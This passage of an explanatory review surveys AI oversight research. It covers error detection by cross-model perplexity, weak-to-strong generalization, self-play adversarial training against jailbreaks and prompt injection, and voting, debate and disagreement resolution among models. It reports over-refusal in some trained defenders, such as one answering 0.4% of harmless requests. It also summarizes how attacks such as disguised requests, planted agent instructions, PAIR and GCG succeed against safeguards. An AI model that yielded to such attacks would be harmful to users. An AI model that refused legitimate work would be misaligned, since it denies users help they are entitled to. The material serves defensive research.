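Nearly three quarters of the flags therefore led to a change, which is a good use of expensive expert time. The study can't show how many wrong labels the models missed, because nobody reviewed the remaining 4,554 items. The corrected test may also be biased towards models like the ones that did the flagging, as Philippov and colleagues point out, because a label could change only if the models had disputed it.

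### Measuring one model's surprise at another's answer

All these studies compare finished answers, which means paying for a second model to write one. Gorbett and Jana avoid this cost because their second model only reads the first model's answer. At each token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Cross-model perplexity measures how improbable the second model found the tokens that the first model actually wrote. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives the t-th one probability pₜ, then

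CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ ln pₜ)

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the second model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. Their product is 0.01, the square root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is 1/0.1, or 10. If both probabilities are 0.5, the perplexity is 2. A perplexity of 10 is what the answer would get if the second model had chosen each token from ten equally likely options.

Cross-model entropy ignores which token the first model wrote and measures how unsure the second model was at each position. With pₜ(v) for the probability of token v at position t, and v running over the whole vocabulary,

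CME = −(1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

Suppose two models are asked which year the United States entered the Second World War, and the first answers 1942 as a single token. If the second model gives 1941 a probability of 0.98 and 1942 a probability of 0.02, the perplexity is 50 and the entropy is only about 0.1. If it spreads its probability evenly over 50 years, including 1942, the perplexity is still 50, but the entropy is 3.9. So a high perplexity can mean that the second model strongly favors a different answer or that it is uncertain, and the entropy helps to tell these apart.

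Gorbett and Jana tested both measures on seven models from five families, all far smaller than today's leading systems, with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. They used up to 15 pairs of models on each of four tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with a passage to read; TriviaQA without the passage; and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

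Each measure's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, while the first model's own entropy averaged 0.59. Perplexity did better in 12 of the 15 model pairs. The largest gap came from two models of about the same size. OLMo-3 7B's entropy detected its own wrong answers no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50, while Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity on OLMo's answers reached 0.90. A confident model has low entropy whether or not it is right, so its entropy can't reveal a confident mistake.

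The table gives averages for the pairs in which the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first.

| Warning signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Asking the second model if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
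| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers too, and the answers are compared | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| First model answers ten times, grouped by meaning | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Perplexity does worse than the first model's own entropy on both versions of TriviaQA, though only slightly on the version without a passage. It does worst when the second model has little knowledge that the first lacks. On the version with a passage, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were almost equally accurate, at 64% and 65%. Qwen's perplexity on Mistral's answers scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. A correct answer can also get a high perplexity because the second model would have worded it differently.

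The last two methods in the table require whole new answers, and Gorbett and Jana estimate that this takes ten to a hundred times as much compute as a single reading. The extra compute improves results very little on MMLU, where an answer is one letter. It helps much more on arithmetic, where comparing final answers scores 0.90 and perplexity only 0.62. But the 0.90 overstates how useful the method is for oversight. Qwen2.5 7B solves 90% of the GSM8K problems, so comparing a weaker model's answers with Qwen's is close to marking them against an answer key.

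In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the experiments don't cover a supervisor that is weaker than the model it checks, which is the situation that makes oversight hard. The MMLU results are somewhat encouraging because the size of the accuracy gap made no detectable difference to how well perplexity worked. Gorbett and Jana suggest that using models from different families mattered more. But on TriviaQA with a passage, a larger gap did help.

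### What a student's disagreement with its teacher measures

Other researchers have studied weaker supervisors directly, by training a strong model on a weak model's labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels written by the much weaker GPT-2. GPT-4 ended up more accurate than its teacher, though not as accurate as when it learned from correct labels. The more a student still disagreed with its teacher after training, the more it had improved on the teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this observation into a theorem. They call the remaining disagreement the misfit, and they prove that under certain conditions

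student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where each quantity is an average squared difference.

A shop sells apples for 10 pence each. The teacher labels one apple as 14 pence and two apples as 23. The student can learn only a fixed price per apple, and 12 pence fits these labels best, so it predicts 12 and 24. The teacher is off by 4 and 3 pence, for an average squared error of 12.5. The student's predictions differ from the labels by 2 and 1, for an average squared difference of 2.5. They differ from the true prices by 2 and 4, so the student's average squared error is 10, which equals 12.5 minus 2.5.

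The student copied the teacher's overcharge of 2 pence per apple but dropped the rest of the teacher's error, which no fixed price could produce. Someone who knew only the misfit could conclude that the student had improved by at least 2.5, but could not tell that an error of 10 remained.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The answers are numbers, and the training minimises squared error.
- The rules the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also a rule it can learn. This is true if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network.
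- The student finds the rule in that set that fits the teacher's labels best.
- The true rule is in the set.

The proof is geometric. The student's rule is the point in the set closest to the teacher's labels, and the truth is another point in the same set. The lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth therefore form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

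The condition that the student can learn the true rule matters most in practice. Suppose the shop offers a discount and actually charges 14 pence for one apple and 23 for two. The teacher is now perfect, the student again settles on 12 pence per apple, and the misfit is again 2.5, but it now measures how much worse the student is than the teacher. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they swapped the strong and weak networks in their simulations. They also saw it without a swap when they reduced the data for the earlier stage of training, because the smaller network then learned the more useful representation. An observer therefore can't tell from the misfit alone whether the student is better or worse than the teacher.

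A second version of the theorem covers a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of labels, but it adds error terms. Charikar and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets of molecular properties, with a large pretrained network as the student and much smaller ones as teachers, and the gains closely tracked the misfit. They also suggest choosing among students trained by different teachers by subtracting each student's misfit from its teacher's error and taking the lowest result. On one dataset, this picked the best of eight students. But all eight had true errors between 0.04 and 0.17 above the calculated figure, so the rule was more useful for ranking students than for guaranteeing how good they were. It also requires some correct labels to measure the teacher's error.

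The later paper *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, where a model assigns probabilities to categories. Misfit here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and depends on which set comes first. To get the guarantee, developers have to put the student's probabilities first during training, the reverse of the usual practice. For students whose rules don't form a convex set, the theorem covers a weighted average of k students, with an extra error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

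Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, no longer need the convex set or the assumption that the student can learn the true rule. Their inequality holds on average over training runs and adds a remainder, ε:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

The inequality guarantees an improvement only if the misfit is larger than ε. In Xu and colleagues' formula, ε is the student's distance from the truth multiplied by its distance from the average of all the teachers that could have produced that student. They prove that in one kind of linear regression, a large enough student reduces ε to zero while the misfit stays positive, so the student is guaranteed to beat its teacher. Outside such cases the difficulty remains, because nobody can calculate the student's distance from the truth without the right answers. The distance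 from the average teacher is easier to influence, and Xu and colleagues suggest averaging the labels of several teachers to approximate the ideal one.

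## The case for training a model against an attacker

A committee of models depends on coming across inputs that its members disagree about, and these become rarer as the members improve. In adversarial training, an attacker generates difficult inputs, and once developers have trained the target model on them, the attacker has to find new ones. On this view, conflict between models is most useful as a source of training examples that people would not have thought to write.

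The argument is strongest for failures that rarely appear in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of plainly worded harmful requests and to 40% of those disguised in some unusual way. If one harmful request in a thousand uses the disguise, the average failure rate is about 1.04%. Training that halves the failures on plain requests cuts the average to about 0.54%, which looks like good progress, but anyone who discovers the disguise still succeeds 40% of the time.

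### The objective

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) builds the worst case into the training objective for classifiers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training example and y its correct label. An attacker may change x by any δ in the permitted set S. The loss L is high when the model, with parameters θ, gets the changed example wrong. The inner maximum is the loss from the most damaging change the attacker can make to one example, and E averages that loss over all examples. The outer minimum represents the developer adjusting θ so that even the worst changes do little harm. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum.

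For a chatbot, S might contain every rewording of a request that keeps its meaning, and nobody can search a set that large. Developers therefore use a second model to do the searching. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the resulting game as

min over π_A of max over π_D of E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

The attacker's policy π_A gives the probability of each prompt y_A it might write, and the defender's policy π_D does the same for each reply y_D. The judge's score r runs from −1 to 1, with −1 for an unsafe reply and zero or more for a safe one. The attacker's objective is to lower the average score, and the defender's is to raise it.

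A trained attacker only approximates the maximum in the first formula. If the attacker never tries a certain disguise, the defender never trains on it. Most disputes about this method stem from such gaps in the attacker's search.

### Where the attacks come from

The simplest source of attacks is a fixed set. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and developers can reuse such a set with little effort. But a model trained on it may learn to recognise the wording of known attacks without learning what makes them harmful.

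In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this on tool-using agents that read material containing planted instructions. They rewrote 48 standard attacks to fit more naturally into the agent's work, without changing the attacker's goal or the position of the planted text. Against three existing defences, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 21%, from 8% to 54% and from 15% to 33%.

Automated red teaming uses a model to write the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier detected tens of thousands of offensive replies. Their methods for generating questions ranged from prompting the first model to training it by reinforcement learning.

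*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) addresses how to train a classifier that must almost never fail. It assumes that overseers can recognise a catastrophic failure in any example but can't check every example in use. People might examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, for instance, but not hundreds of millions afterwards. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, it proposes instead measuring the failure rate on inputs designed to cause failure, and how hard it is to find a new input that causes one. Most later work reports the first measure, as an attack success rate.

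An attacker trained against a fixed model tends to keep using the first trick that works. When Liu and colleagues trained one this way and sorted its output into 35 known tactics, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic. To prevent this, they trained the attacker and the model together, so that a trick stops working soon after the attacker finds it.

### One round of self-play

In the Self-RedTeam system, a single model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. Each round starts with a seed request, which may be harmful (write a program that deletes government files) or harmless (write one that reads public government files). The attacker rewrites the request to make a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten request, and neither side sees the other's reasoning.

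A judge model, WildGuard, then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains or loses points for whether its reply was harmful and for whether it was right to refuse or answer. If each part is worth one point, the defender gains 2 for refusing a harmful request and loses 2 for giving a harmful answer to it. It also gains 2 for properly answering a harmless request, but refusing one scores 0, because the point gained for a harmless reply cancels the point lost for a mistaken refusal. The attacker receives the opposite score, with small adjustments for following the format and keeping the meaning of the seed.

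The harmless seeds are essential. Without them, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

After each batch of rounds, training reinforces whatever scored well in each role, and the next batch pits the updated attacker against the updated defender. Half of the seeds go to the defender unaltered, so it also keeps training on plain requests. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on a fixed set of attacks, mainly because the model has to write the attacks.

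### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender replies safely to every possible prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose some prompt drew an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

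The proof is sound but depends heavily on the option to refuse. It doesn't show how helpful the defender is, and "safe" means safe in the judge's opinion. Liu and colleagues also state explicitly that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to each prompt separately, including prompts the attacker never sends. This rules out even an occasional unsafe reply, whereas the earlier theorem concerns the average. But Wen, He and colleagues say that computing such an equilibrium is generally infeasible for a large language model, so in practice they only approximate it.

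Researchers disagree about whether the game between attacker and defender should be zero-sum. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, point out that a zero-sum attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their attacker earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which uses one model for both roles, keeps the zero-sum form and credits it with stabilising training.

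Paulus and colleagues also object to sharing one set of parameters between the attacker and defender. They argue that a model is unsafe as a defender if it can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions. Wen and colleagues likewise train two separate models, because opposite goals pull shared parameters in opposite directions. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the judge in the same loop as the attacker and defender, with almost no human labelling. It reports safety gains of 10% to 30% for the defender.

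### Attack success and refusals

Liu and colleagues trained five models. Four had already had standard safety training, and the fifth was a version of Llama 3.1 with its safeguards removed. The table shows results, in per cent, before and after training with Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, which are two collections of test requests, and on XSTest. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer. Lower figures are better in the first two columns, and higher figures are better in the last two.

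| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.5 → 17.8 | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 87.2 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.8 → 16.1 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.1 → 6.4 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 95.6 → 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 → 14.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 94.9 |
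| Llama 3.1 8B, safeguards removed | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 98.8 → 92.0 |

Training makes the four ordinary models safer, though far from completely safe, and adds few unwanted refusals. The paper's headline reduction of up to 95% corresponds to plainly worded requests to Llama, where the attack success rate fell from an already low 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised requests from WildJailbreak still succeeded against the trained Qwen models between 37% and 54% of the time.

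The refusal columns matter because a model can score well on safety by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. Liu and colleagues also tested LLM-LAT, an earlier kind of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activations. It almost eliminated harmful replies from Llama, but the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Self-play also made ordinary conversation worse. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the 14B model's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Training on a fixed set of attacks caused a similar drop, so the attacker wasn't the cause. Mixing in examples of the model's own earlier good answers raised the rate to 38.1% but lost some of the safety gain. The figures in the table include this correction.

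Later systems report larger improvements. Paulus and colleagues, at Meta, had their judge choose the better of two replies, because models are less reliable at giving a single reply a score. Wen and colleagues first taught their attacker 20 ways of rewriting requests. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study, trained the attacker alone before letting the defender learn. All of them used Qwen2.5 7B as a defender, which allows a comparison of sorts:

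| Study | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 27.8 → 16.1 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Paulus and colleagues | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 36.3 → 5.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
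| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 99.2 → 88.8 | 95.6 → 93.6 |

The starting figures are all for the same untrained model, yet on HarmBench they range from 18.8% to 36.3%. The studies used different judges and test procedures, so only the change within a row means much. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their defender, with a smaller attacker, answers 95.6% of XSTest, compared with about 82% for its two rivals. But they took the rivals' figures from Paulus and colleagues, whose tests gave the untrained model 82.4%. None of the three defenders lost much relative to its own starting point.

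The side effect was larger on Llama, where the defender that Paulus and colleagues trained answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8%. They also trained Llama with Liu and colleagues' code and measured 72.8%, but Liu and colleagues' paper reports 93.6%. The two groups used different judges and separate training runs, so it's hard to say how much of the discrepancy reflects a difference between the models.

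For an agent, refusing is rarely the right response to a planted instruction, because the user's task is still legitimate. Yang and colleagues therefore reward each step for both resisting the attack and advancing the task. A step earns 2 points for rejecting the attack and loses 8 if the attack succeeds. It also earns 1.2 for advancing the task or loses 2.5 for failing to. Rejecting the attack and continuing the task therefore scores 3.2, while rejecting it and giving up scores −0.5. This training cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%, and the agent completed 83.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier defence.

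### Does the attacker need to learn?

These results show that training on attacks helps, but they don't yet show that the attacker has to learn alongside the defender, which is the resource-intensive part.

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with the same training on a fixed set of attacks. For the 14B model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 37.2% with self-play and 50.5% with fixed attacks. The differences were smaller on HarmBench (6.4% against 8.4%) and on DAN, a set of well-known jailbreak prompts (10.6% against 10.4%). The training seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so self-play had its clearest advantage on the test closest to its training data.

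Paulus and colleagues tested an attacker that wrote new prompts but did not learn. WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded 16.6% of the time, up from 8.5% with an attacker that learned. Using a judge that scored each reply separately, instead of comparing replies, raised the success rate to 30.8%, so the judging method mattered more than whether the attacker learned.

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training against a learning attacker made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but easier to attack than training against a frozen attacker did. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time with the learning attacker and 12.7% with the frozen one. However, the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, while the one trained against the learning attacker answered 94.5%. A defender trained with no attacker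 answered only 49.6% of the disguised harmless requests.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison, giving every variant the same budget and number of examples. It trains a guard, a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach a chatbot, using an attacker that keeps a growing library of strategies and learns which to combine. Averaged over nine tests, the guard caught 89.6% of harmful requests after training on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker, 92.5% when that attacker wrote fresh attacks without developing further, and 95.0% when the attacker kept adapting to the guard. The attacker's continued adaptation helped, but the guard achieved most of its performance without it.

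### Attackers the defender has not met

A defender trained against one attacker might still fail against others. Liu and colleagues tested theirs with three established attack methods. PAIR repeatedly revises a prompt based on the model's replies, and its success rate against the 14B model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of AutoDAN, which optimises prompts automatically, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66% against the 14B model and from 88% to 80% against the 7B model.

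Other groups found much the same pattern. Paulus and colleagues' training cut PAIR's success rate against their Qwen defender from 45.0% to 7.2%. They deliberately concentrated on attacks in readable language, and GCG, which adds unreadable strings to a request, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, compared with 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Wen and colleagues reduced the success rates of five unfamiliar methods, but the strongest still worked 54.7% of the time, and the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. Robustness therefore carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but least reliably to multi-turn ones, which were rare in these defenders' training.

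Qi and colleagues held back whole families of attack from training, grouped by how they work rather than by their wording. During training, the success rate of those families against the guard fell from 54% to 26%, while a guard trained on a fixed pool of strategies still let 49% through. This is good evidence that varied training helps against new kinds of attack. Unlike persistent attackers, though, the held-back attacks didn't adapt to the guard. When Qi and colleagues gave their own attacker up to 60 attempts per request against defenders that other groups had trained in this way, it succeeded 92% to 100% of the time.

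Buhl and colleagues propose checking debaters by freezing one side and continuing to train the other, and the same check is a natural test here. *CoER* (2026) applies it to an agent that had trained against a population of attackers. With the defender frozen, the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59% during further training. Across 1,187 cases, the share in which at least one attack succeeded rose from 0.25% with one attempt to 4.97% with eight. These rates are low, but the newly trained attacker started from one that had trained alongside the defender, so it may have inherited the same blind spots.

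### When the attacker repeats itself or one side always wins

Falling attack success can mean that the defender has become robust or that the attacker has stopped finding new kinds of attack, and the reward curves look alike. Liu and colleagues found that self-play kept the attacks varied, with no tactic making up more than 30% of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained both sides together, but their attacker still settled on a few ways of framing its requests. They attribute this to their training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and strengthens those that score above the group's average. They suspect that this narrowness explains why 24% of the DAN prompts still worked against their defender.

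*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how collapse can do harm in an experiment with an agent. The researchers added a trained attacker's output, nearly all of which followed two templates, to a fixed set of attacks. After the defender trained on the mixture, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, although the average across unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The agent also completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking it, down from 61.9% to 49.5%.

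To make an attacker more varied, Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that encourage less predictable wording. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. They conclude that the attacker has to be rewarded for using different strategies, because it can phrase the same trick in many ways.

He and colleagues built such a reward. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and the system keeps a dictionary of the strategies it has seen. The attacker earns more for a successful attack that the dictionary explains poorly. They trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each successive phase and tested it on an unfamiliar family of attacks. With the new reward, the success rate of that family fell from 50% to 20% over five phases. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. Because the two runs began so far apart, the final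 gap of five points is a fairer measure of the benefit.

Their complete method kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, but the variety of attacks in training was not the only reason. The defender also learns to check whether its next action follows from the user's task, which an attacker can't rewrite. Adding this check to the earlier training, which used two attack templates, had already reduced the success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%.

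Training also stalls when one side always wins. GRPO trains a model on differences in score within a group of attempts, so a defender that deflects every attack, or fails every time, has nothing to learn from. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both models from scratch, the defender came to dominate, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Wen and colleagues ran into a simpler obstacle, because ordinary safety-trained models often refused to write attacks.

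Both groups responded by training the attacker first. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped this step, the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender rose from 21.8% to 32.1% over three runs, though the runs without it varied widely. A larger attacker also cut the success rate, from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the defender then answered fewer disguised harmless requests (88.8%, down from 95.6%).

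## The case for settling disagreement

Debate and adversarial training both reward a model for beating another model. Critics of this approach think disagreements should be settled instead. If the models' mistakes are mostly random, a vote cancels them out. If the question is hard, the models can compare their reasoning and look for the error. The critics also distrust rewarding models for winning, because that rewards persuasiveness, and a weak judge often can't tell a persuasive argument from a correct one.

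### Majority voting

The mathematical case for voting goes back to a theorem about group decisions that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

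With five such models the figure is 83.7%, with eleven it is 92.2%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. Nobody has to train a debater or follow an argument, and the supervisor doesn't need to know which model is best. (The theorem also works in reverse. If each of three models is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.)

Condorcet's result requires every voter to be right more often than not and the votes to be independent, meaning that whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. Keeping the voters apart doesn't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never influence each other can still share evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, they tend to go wrong together.

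Suppose three quarters of the questions are plain and each model gets 90% of them right, while the rest contain a trap and each model gets only 10% of those right. Each model is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three models is right only 73.6% of the time, because voting lowers accuracy on the trap questions. Adding more models can never raise that above 75%, the share of plain questions. Experiments would have to measure how many traps language models have in common.

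Voting also ignores the reasons behind an answer, so two models that guessed the same answer will outvote one that has a proof of a different answer. And voting doesn't work for many tasks, such as writing a biography or a program, because no two models write the same one. Both problems are reasons to let the models read each other's work.

### Multi-agent debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simple way to settle disagreement. Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning, with a request to update its own answer. The copies repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, by which time they have usually converged.

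In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model answered 225 gems and the other 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy corrected its number of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds, and got 560. A round later it changed its answer to 595, the correct total (175 + 140 + 280). A vote between the two original answers would have been a tie.

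Although the method is called debate, it aims for agreement and no model wins. Du and colleagues call the prompt that asks models to update their answers a "consensus prompt", and they distinguish their method from the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed. They describe the models as relatively "agreeable" and suspect that training on human feedback made them so. Prompts that made the models slower to change their answers led to longer discussions and better final answers.

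Their results are now mainly of historical interest. They used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, usually with three copies and two rounds of discussion, and tested it on a hundred problems in each of two areas of mathematics. On arithmetic with six numbers, one copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote of three copies 69.0%, and three copies after discussion 81.8%. On school mathematics problems, the corresponding figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, with margins of about four points, so discussion's gain over voting there may be due to chance. The comparison also favors discussion because it uses more computation than a single vote among three copies.

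In some cases in these experiments, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one, which a vote on the initial answers could never achieve. Some groups also settled on a wrong answer, and the copies then confidently confirmed that it was correct and that everyone agreed.

### Finding the crux

In multi-agent debate, the model copies must work out for themselves what they disagree about. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives them a procedure taken from human mediation, in which a third party helps people reach agreement instead of ruling on who is right. Its central idea is the crux, the premise, step or subquestion that produces the disagreement.

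Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, each receives the other's answer and reasoning, and has up to five turns to do the following:

- List every specific conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption.
- Compare the two sides of each conflict and record which is stronger, or that neither is convincing.
- Keep its answer or adopt the other model's, then write out fresh reasoning and state its confidence as low, medium or high.

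The exchange stops as soon as the answers match. A weaker model, the judge, then reads the final positions. It may accept or override an agreed answer. If the answers still differ, it decides which reasoning is better.

In one example, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and then say which intermediate result is correct. GPT-4o chose 6 and Claude chose 3/7. Each persuaded the other on the first turn, so they swapped answers, and on the second turn they swapped back. On the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again and Claude stayed there, having noticed that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left out one of the sevens. The correct solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7. The disagreement depended on whether a solution has to use all four numbers, which the puzzle already required. In an ordinary debate on the same puzzle, the model defending 3/7 found the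 same flaw, and the judge chose correctly.

### What 62.1% against 49.2% shows

Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions: GPQA, SuperGPQA and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. They used two pairs of models as advisers and two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, as judges. They kept only questions on which exactly one adviser was right. In the debate condition, each adviser had to defend its original answer for five rounds. In double consultancy, both advisers argued for their answers at the same length without seeing each other's arguments. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over the judges and question sets.

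| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and by 12.9 points on average. But because exactly one adviser was right each time, a judge who tossed a coin between them would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than that, so the headline comparison is with a method that had failed in this setting. Double consultancy is a tougher comparison, and it beat resolution for one of the two pairs. Always taking the answer of Claude or Kimi, the stronger adviser in each pair, would have beaten everything on average. (A supervisor would need some questions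 with known answers to find out which adviser is stronger.)

The best evidence for resolution comes from a second test, in which the researchers dropped questions until each adviser in a pair was right about half the time, leaving no stronger adviser to rely on. Resolution averaged about 59% over the 12 combinations, and debate about 42%. On GPQA, resolution scored between 66% and 77%, so the advisers benefited from each other's reasoning.

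Resolution was much less useful on the hardest questions. On Humanity's Last Exam in the main test, GPT-4o and Claude led the judges to the right answer about 38% of the time when the two models talked to each other (resolution) and 57% when they were kept apart (double consultancy).

Under resolution, the choice of judge hardly affects the score. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the advisers reached agreement on 607 questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer on 605 of them. In debate, the choice can matter a great deal. When GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking debated GPQA questions, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 69.2% of the time and Gemma 46.8%. Jiang and colleagues present resolution's insensitivity to the judge as a strength, since a weak supervisor can still get good answers, but it also means that the supervisor isn't checking anything. They acknowledge that they assume broadly honest advisers,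 and say that dishonest ones would defeat both debate and resolution. Defenders of debate would disagree that it fails in this case, because its zero-sum reward gives each model an incentive to expose the other, which resolution does not.

Jiang and colleagues also offer a theorem that resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough. If q is the judge's chance of picking the right side of an unresolved dispute, then approximately

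accuracy with resolution = P(both advisers end up right) + q × P(they still disagree)

In debate the advisers never reach agreement, so accuracy is q. The proof assumes that q falls to 1/2 as the judge's own ability to solve the problem falls to zero, whatever the debaters say. It therefore assumes that debate can't help a judge who can't solve the problem, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate because they thought such a judge might still be able to check the one step in dispute.

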